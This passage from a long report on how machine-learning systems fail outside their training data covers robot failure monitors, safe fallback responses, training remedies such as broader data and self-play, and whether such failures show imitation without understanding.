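1. The robot's policy plans a sequence of actions, say 16, carries out the first 8 and plans again. The last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one.
2. STAC samples many possible plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old and new sets over those shared moments. It compares whole sets because a policy may have two good ways round an obstacle, and single samples could differ by chance.
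3. It adds up these distances during the run.
4. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold that 95% of successful practice runs stayed below.

A robot can also fail while acting consistently, for example by stalling or by putting an object in the wrong place. For these cases, Sentinel sends a video of the run so far, along with the task and time limit, to GPT-4o or a similar model, which judges whether the robot is making progress.

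One test involved two simulated robots closing a box. When the researchers changed the box's dimensions, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of what the robot observes | 100% | 100% |
| Consistency of action (STAC) | 99% | 7% |
| Progress on video (GPT-4o) | 69% | 5% |
| Consistency and progress (Sentinel) | 100% | 10% |

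The novelty detectors raised an alarm on every run with an unfamiliar box, so they couldn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. When failures came mainly from lack of progress, STAC caught only 44%, but the two monitors together caught 93%. When a real robot pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Across all tasks, it caught more than 97% of failures.

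STAC's threshold limits false alarms to about 5%, but only on runs similar to the successful ones used to set it. Agia offers no guarantee about how many failures STAC will catch. Such a guarantee would also require recordings of failures.

Later results are less favourable to monitoring consistency. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded a policy's internal features during successful demonstrations, found the main directions in which they vary, and measured how far new features lay outside those directions. This monitor beat STAC in all 13 settings where the paper compared them. On 11 tasks with one policy, it scored between 87% and 99.7% on a measure that combines precision with the share of failures caught, while STAC scored between 56% and 79%.

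These experiments tested STAC without the video monitor, so they don't show that Sentinel as a whole is worse. Zhao and colleagues also designed the unfamiliar conditions so that the robot would need help, which probably made novelty a better predictor of failure than it was with the boxes. A novelty monitor seems most useful when a robot usually fails in unfamiliar conditions, and it will raise more false alarms as the robot gets better at handling them.

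### Choosing a safe response

Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot always has to do something, even when a monitor indicates that it can't trust its perception. The right response depends on the consequences of an error as well as its probability. A drone may not need to respond if it fails to detect a distant bird, but it does if it fails to detect a nearby tree.

Stopping suits a robot arm that isn't holding anything fragile or heavy over a person. On a freeway, stopping can turn a possible error into a serious crash. A driver approaching from behind at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 109 metres to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stopped car until the driver is 80 metres away, braking alone won't prevent a collision. Pulling onto the shoulder is better if there is one, but the car then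 has to find a clear space using the perception software that may have caused the alarm. Sinha and colleagues give a similar example of a drone that lands on a busy road because its sensors are too limited to find a better place.

Slowing down gives the system more time and more images. At half the speed, the same driver would need only 39 metres to stop. However, a car much slower than the traffic around it is also a hazard, and slowing doesn't correct a bad decision, as in the San Antonio flood.

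Engineers can also provide a simpler backup controller, such as one that follows fixed rules to keep the car in its lane and brake for obstacles. It helps only if it fails independently of the main system, for example because it has its own sensors. The car also has to switch to it early enough, since a lane-keeping program that can recover from a drift of half a metre may be useless once the car is sliding off the road. Some monitors are too slow for this. In Agia's tests, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at freeway speed would travel 420 metres.

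A person can often make sense of a scene that confuses software, but asking one remotely introduces other errors. The person may see only part of the scene, through the same glare or dirty lens as the software, and may have to answer before the situation changes. If 98% of alarms are false, a reviewer who always answers "carry on" will be right 98% of the time, so long shifts encourage that habit. Even a simple question can get a wrong answer, as when a remote assistant in Michigan told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. For such decisions, the car could require a second opinion before it overrides its own evidence of danger. It also needs a safe response that doesn't involve a person, in case the connection drops.

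The timing of a request for help matters too. If a robot asks too late, the person first has to undo its mistakes, and if it asks too early, the person wastes effort on things it can already do. Zhao and colleagues measured how timing affects learning when a robot collects expert corrections, as in DAgger. They had a simulated expert take over a drawer-opening task at different points, then retrained the robot on the same number of expert actions each time. The retrained robot succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had waited until step 80.

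The remaining option is to narrow the operational design domain, so that the system encounters fewer situations it can't handle. Waymo did this when it kept its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. Developers can also restrict how the system behaves. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone should avoid aggressive manoeuvres in regions where it has little data, because errors in its model of its own motion would do more damage there.

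Restricting a system to permitted conditions works only for conditions that engineers can name and the system can recognise in time. A ban on driving in heavy rain doesn't help a car that is already halfway across a bridge when the rain begins, so the car also needs a plan for leaving the permitted conditions. A restriction can also move risk elsewhere, since a car kept off freeways will drive more miles on streets with pedestrians and cyclists. The system still needs a monitor, and a smaller share of the monitor's alarms will be correct. If a restriction cuts unfamiliar inputs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the share of correct alarms from the detector in the earlier example falls from 1.9% to about 0.2%.

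## Do broader data or different training close the gap?

Monitors and fallback plans limit the harm from unfamiliar inputs, but making a system better at handling those inputs requires changing its training data or how it learns. The evidence is strongest for broader data, though it is not always clear whether a system trained on it has learned to generalise or whether the training data simply included more of the test conditions.

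### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with text by training on 400 million captioned pictures. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest match. CLIP lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy on the replication of the ImageNet test, where most classifiers lost about 12. It also did unusually well on sketches and on objects seen from odd angles, and years of work on special training methods had produced no comparable results.

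CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its effective robustness. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under distribution shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
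|---|---|---|
| Number of pictures | Earlier studies trained on random subsets | None |
| Captions in training | Same 463,622 ImageNet pictures, with captions or with class labels | Little or none |
| Phrases used in testing | More than 100 experiments with different wordings | None beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
| Contrastive loss, which rewards similar representations for matching pairs | Several contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet alone | Little or none |
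| Mix of pictures | A more varied collection from the website Flickr | Large |

In the Flickr experiment, researchers trained a network on 15 million pictures without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, while a CLIP model trained on the same pictures with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Captions therefore helped mainly by making a varied collection easier to assemble, since nobody had to label the pictures. The researchers didn't identify which property of the mix was responsible.

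### Generalisation or coverage?

CLIP might recognise a sketch of a dog because it learned from varied pictures what dogs look like in general, or because its training data contained sketches of dogs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues searched LAION, a public collection of web images, for near-copies of the test sketches and found them for 3.1% of the sketches. They then removed 8.3 million training pictures, each closer to some test sketch than anything in ImageNet was, and trained CLIP again. Its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained on ImageNet alone with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures would score about 14% on the sketches.

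That result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because removing the closest matches to a sketched dog leaves plenty of other sketches in the data. A year later, part of the same team removed the whole style. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and used most of them to train software that separates photographs from renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and the like). The data from the earlier experiment contained at least 11 million renditions. The researchers then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million pictures and tested it on photographs and renditions.

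| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. It still did far better than guessing, so some of its knowledge carried over. But with training sets of 4 to 57 million pictures, models trained only on photographs got about 40% as many renditions right as models trained on random web pictures. More photographs didn't narrow that gap, although a model that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

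Varied training data can help even when it doesn't include the test style. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained smaller CLIP models on controlled data mixtures and tested them on sketches of particular classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
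| The same, plus sketches of other classes that were possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last, so the model did generalise to a style it hadn't seen. Adding sketches of unrelated things raised that to 70%. But adding sketches of only some of the possible answers made the model slightly worse, probably because it learned to choose one of those answers whenever the picture was a sketch. All the models failed on very simple doodles, so variety didn't help with every style.

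Newer models that combine vision and language have a related weakness. Developers often build them by joining an image network to a language model with a small network called an adapter. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tested concepts, such as zebras, that the image network and the language model each recognised separately. When the researchers left a concept out of the paired pictures and text used to train the combined model, it failed to recognise that concept in every case.

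### More driving data

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Waymo studied what happens when a driving model gets more data and computing power. The company trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using 447,000 hours of driving by its human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. Each network received five seconds of information about the road, the traffic lights and nearby road users, then predicted how eight of those road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

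For the best network at each level of computing power C, the prediction loss closely followed this formula:

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows, and L∞ is a floor that more computing power doesn't lower. The floor may come from how unpredictable people are, or from the limited data and simplified inputs. With ten times the computing power, the best choice was a network about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

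The researchers then briefly trained the networks further to follow a route and tested them in 30-second simulated driving scenarios. Failures fell steadily as computing power rose. In Waymo's earlier ChauffeurNet experiment, by contrast, the network that best predicted human driving drove badly. The results are compatible because ChauffeurNet's versions differed in their training objectives, while these networks differed almost entirely in scale.

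The result's implications for unfamiliar situations are less clear. Scaling involved both larger networks and more data from the same fleet, and the researchers didn't test cities that were absent from training. The simulator counted a drive as a failure if the car crashed or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the score partly measures imitation. Even this collection would contain only about six examples of an event that occurs once in a million miles.

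One easy source of extra variety is other people's driving. When Baniodeh and colleagues left the Waymo car's own movements out of training, the networks still predicted them reasonably well from what they had learned from other road users. Ten miles of observing others helped about as much as two or three miles of the car's own demonstrations. But Waymo's cars had also recorded the other road users, so the study didn't test data from elsewhere.

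### Training objectives built for shift

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. Some researchers have tried to get more out of the same data by changing that objective. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several environments, such as different regions or hospitals. It divides a model into φ, which turns an input into features, and w, which turns those features into an answer. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to:

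minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘φ), where w must also minimise R_e(w∘φ) in each environment e separately

Suppose the photographs of cows and camels come from two regions. The animal's shape gives the right answer 90% of the time in both, while the background gives it 95% of the time in one region and 80% in the other. When the two features disagree, the background is right 68% of the time in the first region but only 31% in the second. No single way of combining them is best in both regions, but the best way to use the shape alone is the same in both. IRM should therefore discard the background. If the background were right 95% of the time in both regions, IRM would have no basis for discarding it.

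Group-robust training, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group g fares worst:

minimise max_g R_g(h)

Suppose nine in ten examples belong to group 1 and the rest to group 2. One classifier is wrong on 2% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, and another is wrong on 6% of group 1 and 8% of group 2. Ordinary training selects the first because its average error is lower, at 3.8% compared with 6.2%. Group-robust training selects the second, whose average error can't exceed 8% however the proportions of the two groups change. That limit doesn't apply to a third group that was missing from the training data.

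Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to compare such methods fairly. They ran nine methods on seven collections of images, each time holding out one domain, such as a style or location, for the test. They gave every method the same number of tuning attempts and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

| Method | Average accuracy, all seven collections | Accuracy on DomainNet |
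|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 41.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 35.7% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 33.7% |
| CORAL, which matches feature statistics across domains | 67.2% | 41.8% |

CORAL had the best average of the nine, by a trivial margin. IRM and group DRO scored lower mainly because of DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, sketches and other styles. On the other six collections, the four methods averaged between 70.9% and 71.4%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard collections, probably because it used a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on altered copies of each picture).

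IRM did have a large advantage in one case, Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label to a different extent in each domain. IRM was designed to discard this kind of misleading feature. When the researchers chose among trained versions using data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used only data from the training domains, both scored about 52%, close to guessing. IRM had produced a better version, but data from the training domains wasn't enough to identify it.

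DomainBed is a less fair test of group DRO because it measures accuracy on a domain absent from training rather than on the worst group in the training data. In 2026, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* still found large gaps on unseen domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested that the best way to classify cartoons is to collect a few labelled ones, and the later experiments with CLIP support that advice.

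### Practice in place of copying

A driving system can also get experience that no human driver recorded. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning. A typical objective of this kind is:

maximise expected reward + λ × log-probability of the human drivers' actions

The reward penalises bad outcomes even in positions that human drivers never got into. The second term keeps the driving human-like, and λ sets the balance between the two. DAgger also trains a policy on situations that the policy itself gets into, but it needs an expert to label each one, whereas here the simulator computes the consequences.

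The researchers trained their policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and sorted the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, adding reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38%. One would expect this result if imitation is weak in situations that careful drivers avoid.

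Self-play uses no human recordings. Copies of one policy drive all the cars in a simulator, each trained to earn reward, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. *SPACeR* (2025) describes the leading example, GIGAFlow (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025), as evidence that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies.

The main difficulty is that such policies may not drive as people expect. Suppose two cars approach a gap wide enough for one. They pass equally safely whether both give priority to the car going uphill or both give it to the car going downhill. Self-play rewards the two conventions equally, so a policy can drive perfectly among copies of itself and still enter the gap at the same time as a human driver.

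*SPACeR* deals with this by adding a reward for human-like behaviour from a large model of how traffic moves. It performs competitively with the best imitation methods. Human data is therefore useful even to a system that learns by practice, because other drivers' conventions are part of the task.

In both approaches, the policy can learn only about what the simulator contains. If the simulator always gives the policy the exact position of every object, training won't prepare it for glare. Self-play won't teach it to obey a police officer's hand signals unless the simulator includes police officers who give them.

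### Rehearsing rare events

Simulation is most attractive for events that are too rare or dangerous to record. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, note that real attempts use up time, equipment and human effort, and that a failure can damage objects or leave a robot unable to continue. A simulated car can drive into floodwater a thousand times without endangering people or equipment.

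Engineers can build such scenes by hand or generate them with a learned world model, a network that predicts what a system's sensors will record after each action. A world model can produce varied and realistic scenes, but it also learns from recordings. If those contain few floods, the model has to extrapolate to generate one, and the water might look realistic while the car's wheels grip the road as though it were dry.

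A realistic appearance is therefore a weak check. Engineers can learn more by recreating recorded events in the simulator and comparing the simulated outcomes with the real ones. They can also train one system with the generated events and one without, then test both on held-out real examples. The game-engine images that gave every roadside the same texture would have failed this second test.

Generated events also distort frequencies. Suppose one puddle in 1,000 is dangerously deep, but engineers make it one in ten in the simulated data so that the network sees enough examples. The odds of a deep puddle in that data are 111 times too high. If the network estimates a 50% chance that an ambiguous puddle is deep, the true chance is only about 0.9%. A car that should stop at anything above 2% would stop needlessly unless engineers correct the odds afterwards.

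The sketch experiment also suggests that a network can learn to recognise the simulator instead of the hazard if all the simulated scenes contain hazards and all the recorded ones are uneventful. Simulating ordinary scenes as well would remove that clue.

### Adjusting while in use

Another possibility is to let a system adapt to each new input as it arrives, which engineers call test-time adaptation. Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, tried this with Whisper-Tiny, a very small version of Whisper. For each recording, their software:

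1. Transcribes the audio in the usual way.
2. Adds a few adjustable numbers to the decoder's input and produces four more transcripts, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. Uses a separate model, CLAP, to score how well each transcript matches the audio.
4. Adjusts the recogniser to make transcripts with above-average scores more likely.
5. Transcribes the audio again, then restores the original recogniser.

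The researchers compared the method with two older ones, SUTA and SGEM, which rely on the recogniser's own confidence. The table gives word error rates.

| Recordings | No adaptation | SUTA | SGEM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 32.7% | 32.3% | 30.2% | 28.6% |
| Foreign accents | 32.1% | 32.6% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| The 100 most confident transcripts in artificial noise | 83.6% | 122.4% | 63.0% | 45.2% |

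The last row shows the main risk. Whisper-Tiny often gave high confidence to badly wrong answers, and SUTA made the results worse by reinforcing them. The new method avoids this problem by using a separate model, CLAP, to score the answers, but it depends on the accuracy of those scores. They had a moderate correlation of −0.43 with the true error rate, and CLAP works mainly in English. The benefit also varied between groups of speakers. Error fell from 32.7% to 22.9% for Arabic speakers but rose slightly for Korean speakers, from 13.4% to 13.8%.

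For a small recogniser on a phone, the gain may be worthwhile. In artificial noise, the adapted Whisper-Tiny had an error rate of 36.7%, compared with 40.3% for an unadapted model nearly twice its size. The researchers didn't try the largest versions of Whisper, which already make fewer errors. They also tested only recordings that contained speech, so the results don't show whether the method would reduce invented text during silence.

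Restoring the recogniser after every recording prevents a bad adjustment from spoiling the next transcript, but it also prevents the system from learning from experience. Keeping the changes would be even riskier in a car, because the car would then be running software that engineers had not tested.

### Which remedies reach beyond the training data?

| Remedy | Does it enlarge the training distribution? | Does it improve performance beyond it? |
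|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | Barely, by adding a few more rare cases | Little, for image classifiers; unknown for new cities |
| More varied data | Yes | Partly, as with sketches |
| IRM and group DRO | No | Not reliably |
| Reinforcement learning and self-play | Yes, with situations the system gets itself into | Only as far as the simulator is realistic |
| Generated rare events | Yes, if they are realistic | Unproven |
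| Test-time adaptation | No, but it uses each new input | Yes, modestly, with a good judge |

The remedies with the largest measured gains mostly work by adding unfamiliar cases to the training data. This works well when engineers know what is missing, and 13 million renditions did more for CLIP than any special training objective did on DomainBed. It helps less with conditions nobody has thought of. The most encouraging result for those is that models never trained on sketches improved from 19.5% to 30.1% on them, though this was still well short of the 44.3% reached by training on sketches directly.

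## Does failure on unfamiliar cases show imitation without understanding?

Even a CLIP model trained on varied pictures did worse on sketches than one that had trained on sketches too. Some critics take shortfalls like this as proof that a system has copied behaviour without understanding the task. Gavenski and colleagues, for example, call today's imitation learners "sophisticated memorisation machines". The argument has three steps:

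1. A system that understood a task would handle new cases of it.
2. This system fails on new cases.
3. So it doesn't understand the task and only imitates those who do.

The opening premise is too strong, because someone who understands long division can still get the wrong answer with 40-digit numbers or in a noisy room. A more plausible premise is that a system with understanding would handle new cases if nothing else interfered. But then a low score isn't enough to show a lack of understanding, because the critic also has to rule out other causes. For instance, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, but a software update may have been partly responsible, so those failures are weak evidence of what the cars had learned.

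The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which would show at most that the system's understanding is incomplete. A system that lacks part of a skill may still have the rest.

### What a system knows and what it does

So far in this report, "competence" has meant the ability to do a task. Linguists and psychologists use the word more narrowly to mean the knowledge behind an ability, and contrast it with performance, which is what someone does when tested. "Underlying knowledge" is a clearer name for their idea. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why native speakers make mistakes. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows that the past tense of "swim" is "swam".

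Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that anyone comparing people with machines should take the precautions that psychologists take with infants and animals. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists measured where babies looked instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. The same precautions can also confirm a real difference. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim because his vocal tract might have been all that kept him from speaking. He learned some signs but never the grammar.

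Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, or adapting the task to each. For example, image classifiers have to choose each label from a fixed list, and they label some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from a list too, the people agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict. This makes the labels less strange, but it is modest evidence that people and classifiers see similarly, because people chose from a few labels and the classifier from about 1,000.

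The distinction would be useless if it could explain away every failure. Firestone's own counterexample is a study in which nine networks did little or no better than guessing at whether two abstract shapes were the same. People find this task easy, and they chose between the same two answers as the networks, so the networks of that time probably did lack some ability that people have.

### People fail in unfamiliar conditions too

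Firestone also describes an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues searched for changes to a picture of a cat that would make several image classifiers all label it a dog. The classifiers received the picture through a model of the human retina. The changes also fooled people who saw the picture only briefly.

We would say that a glimpse of an altered picture is a poor test of whether those people know what a cat is. Critics don't always make the same allowance for machines. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging a machine against an inflated idea of human ability. The simplest way to guard against it is to give people the same test as the machine.

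### Block's lookup machine

Success can be misleading too. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour without thinking. Its builders have listed every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds a conversation that matches all three lines so far, and so on for the hour. It would pass any test of that length just by matching text. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour and not only on the behaviour.

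One reply to Block is that nobody could build the machine. If a judge can choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the list has to cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Good behaviour over a wide range of conversations is therefore strong practical evidence against pure lookup. Block's argument still works, because it only requires that the machine be possible in principle. Another reply is that the conversation displays the intelligence of the people who compiled the list. Block agreed, and thought this was a reason to deny that the machine was intelligent.

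A learned system can't be a complete lookup table for the same reason. It could still be a patchwork of shortcuts, each of which covers many inputs and fails on different ones. Researchers can't tell whether it is from the score alone.

### Near-perfect directions from an incoherent map

A system can predict well while ignoring almost everything about its subject. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

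The researchers then trained three transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, such as "east, north, north", without giving them a map. One was trained on the shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed, and one on random wandering. The shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

To test whether each model had a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues gave it two different routes to the same junction, with the same destination, and checked whether it allowed the same onward journeys after both. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns. They closed no streets and always left a valid route to the destination.

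| Training routes | Consistency score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest-route model seems to have seldom recovered from even one detour. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. With detours at 1% of turns, roughly 68% of routes of that length would have none, and the model completed almost exactly that share.

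This looks like imitation without understanding, but it is also the behaviour-cloning problem again, because a collection of shortest routes contains no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The model trained on wandering routes had much more data, including routes through many unusual positions, and it coped with detours.

The wandering model also suggests that a system can behave reliably without a coherent map. It scored only 0.50 for consistency, and when the researchers drew the map its directions implied, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over others. It still completed 97% of routes when half its turns were forced. Incoherence is a warning sign, but we can't infer from it how often a system will fail on a particular task.

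### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had discovered that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the law of gravity. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect.

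They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance. When a comparison model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered the right law every time.

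A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so positions alone give little information about one of the masses in the formula. This gave the comparison model an advantage, but it doesn't explain why distance disappeared.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the model's design. The original model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from data that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise to the inputs in training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then measured how well a simple formula could recover the force, or the dimensions of the ellipse, from the network's internal activity. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

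| Past positions available | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network was given two positions, its method was more like Newton's, and when it was given 100, more like Kepler's. The Kepler version made better long-range predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would favour it. The experiment was simpler than the original, with the same gravitational strength in every system, and finding a force represented inside a network doesn't prove that the network could apply it to a new problem. But the experiment does show that the first result did not reflect a general limit of transformers.

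### What Othello models keep track of

In Othello, players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any of their opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Freeborn discusses a 2023 study by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, who trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves, even when the researchers left out large parts of the tree of possible games.

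The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the board from the model's internal activity. It got about 98% of squares right, while a probe of an untrained model failed. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal activity until the probe read a different board. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could produce that board. A model that only recalled memorized move sequences wouldn't adjust its predictions to match an altered board.

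Other tests of these Othello models found limits. Vafa and colleagues included two of the models in their study of routes. The one trained on championship games failed immediately when forced into unusual moves, while the one trained on randomly generated games played almost perfectly. In later work, Vafa and colleagues trained models to write out the whole board. Some of the boards they wrote had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The models had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to choose the next move.

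### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and reported that it eventually won more than 97% of games. The second program lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring while KataGo failed to respond. People could learn the method and use it without a computer.

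KataGo must have learned a great deal about Go that applies to new positions, because nearly every serious game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. But it could not recognize when a ring of stones was about to be captured, which amateurs can do.

In 2024 a related team tested three defences: training on positions that contained the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. The extra training taught the programs to handle particular examples, but not to judge in general whether a ring of stones was safe.

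### Explaining a concept without applying it

An exam can test understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and write haiku with the wrong syllable count. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams written for people are valid for language models only if models misunderstand in the same ways. When a model answers such questions correctly but misunderstands the concept, they call it potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

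"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, create new examples, and edit existing ones. They failed 40% of the creating and editing tasks. They were wrong about 27% of the time on recognition, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 because its scale sets random guessing at 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

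Students also memorise definitions they can't use, and the paper's main results include no human scores on the same tasks. The paper presents some example mistakes as ones that no person who understood the concept would make. The examples about rhymes are persuasive, but those about spotting psychological biases in online posts are less so, because experts may disagree on the right answer.

The models are also old now, and their results differed considerably. In a separate test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so in under 2%. But o3-mini did badly on another of the paper's measures of self-consistency, so extended reasoning hadn't removed the problem.

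### Understanding in degrees

Freeborn proposes that understanding comes in degrees. On his account, a system understands some property of a subject if it contains a model that tracks real patterns in the subject, if that model is stably linked to the world, and if the system uses the model to derive predictions rather than simply memorising cases. It understands more if the model is more compact and keeps working under a wider range of changes that shouldn't matter.

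He makes compactness precise with description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. A hypothesis H compresses data D if:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the length of whatever it leaves unexplained, and L(D) is the length of the data written out in full.

One of Freeborn's examples is a network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and he trained it on 60% of them. A table of the training answers takes about 52,000 bits, while the formula "(a + b) % 113", at 13 characters, takes about 100. The table doesn't cover the other 40% of pairs. The network soon got nearly all its training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as a memorising system would. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%, and its internal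 scores had become organised around the sum of the two numbers.

Freeborn thinks this kind of unity is unusual. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep learning systems typically learn real patterns, but as a patchwork of locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. Ordinary training does little to reorganise a patchwork that already predicts well. In the addition example, the reorganisation depended on a penalty for large weights, which favours simpler solutions. The hypothesis fits KataGo and the Othello models well. It is harder to test on a large commercial model, because nobody knows how to measure the shortest description of what such a model has learned.

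A sceptic can accept all this and still object, along the lines of Mancoridis and colleagues, that we know the typical gaps in human understanding but not those in a machine's. A person who plays Go at championship level will certainly see a threatened ring of stones, so we don't need to check. KataGo plays at that level but missed such threats, and nobody knew until someone searched for a weakness. On this view, even many successes are weak evidence of how a system will handle the next unfamiliar case, and anyone who credits it with understanding should have to show that its knowledge has no such gaps. This is a good reason to be cautious about relying on these systems, but a weaker reason to say that they only imitate, since imitation can't explain correct answers to sums absent from training or proofs of theorems that nobody had proved.

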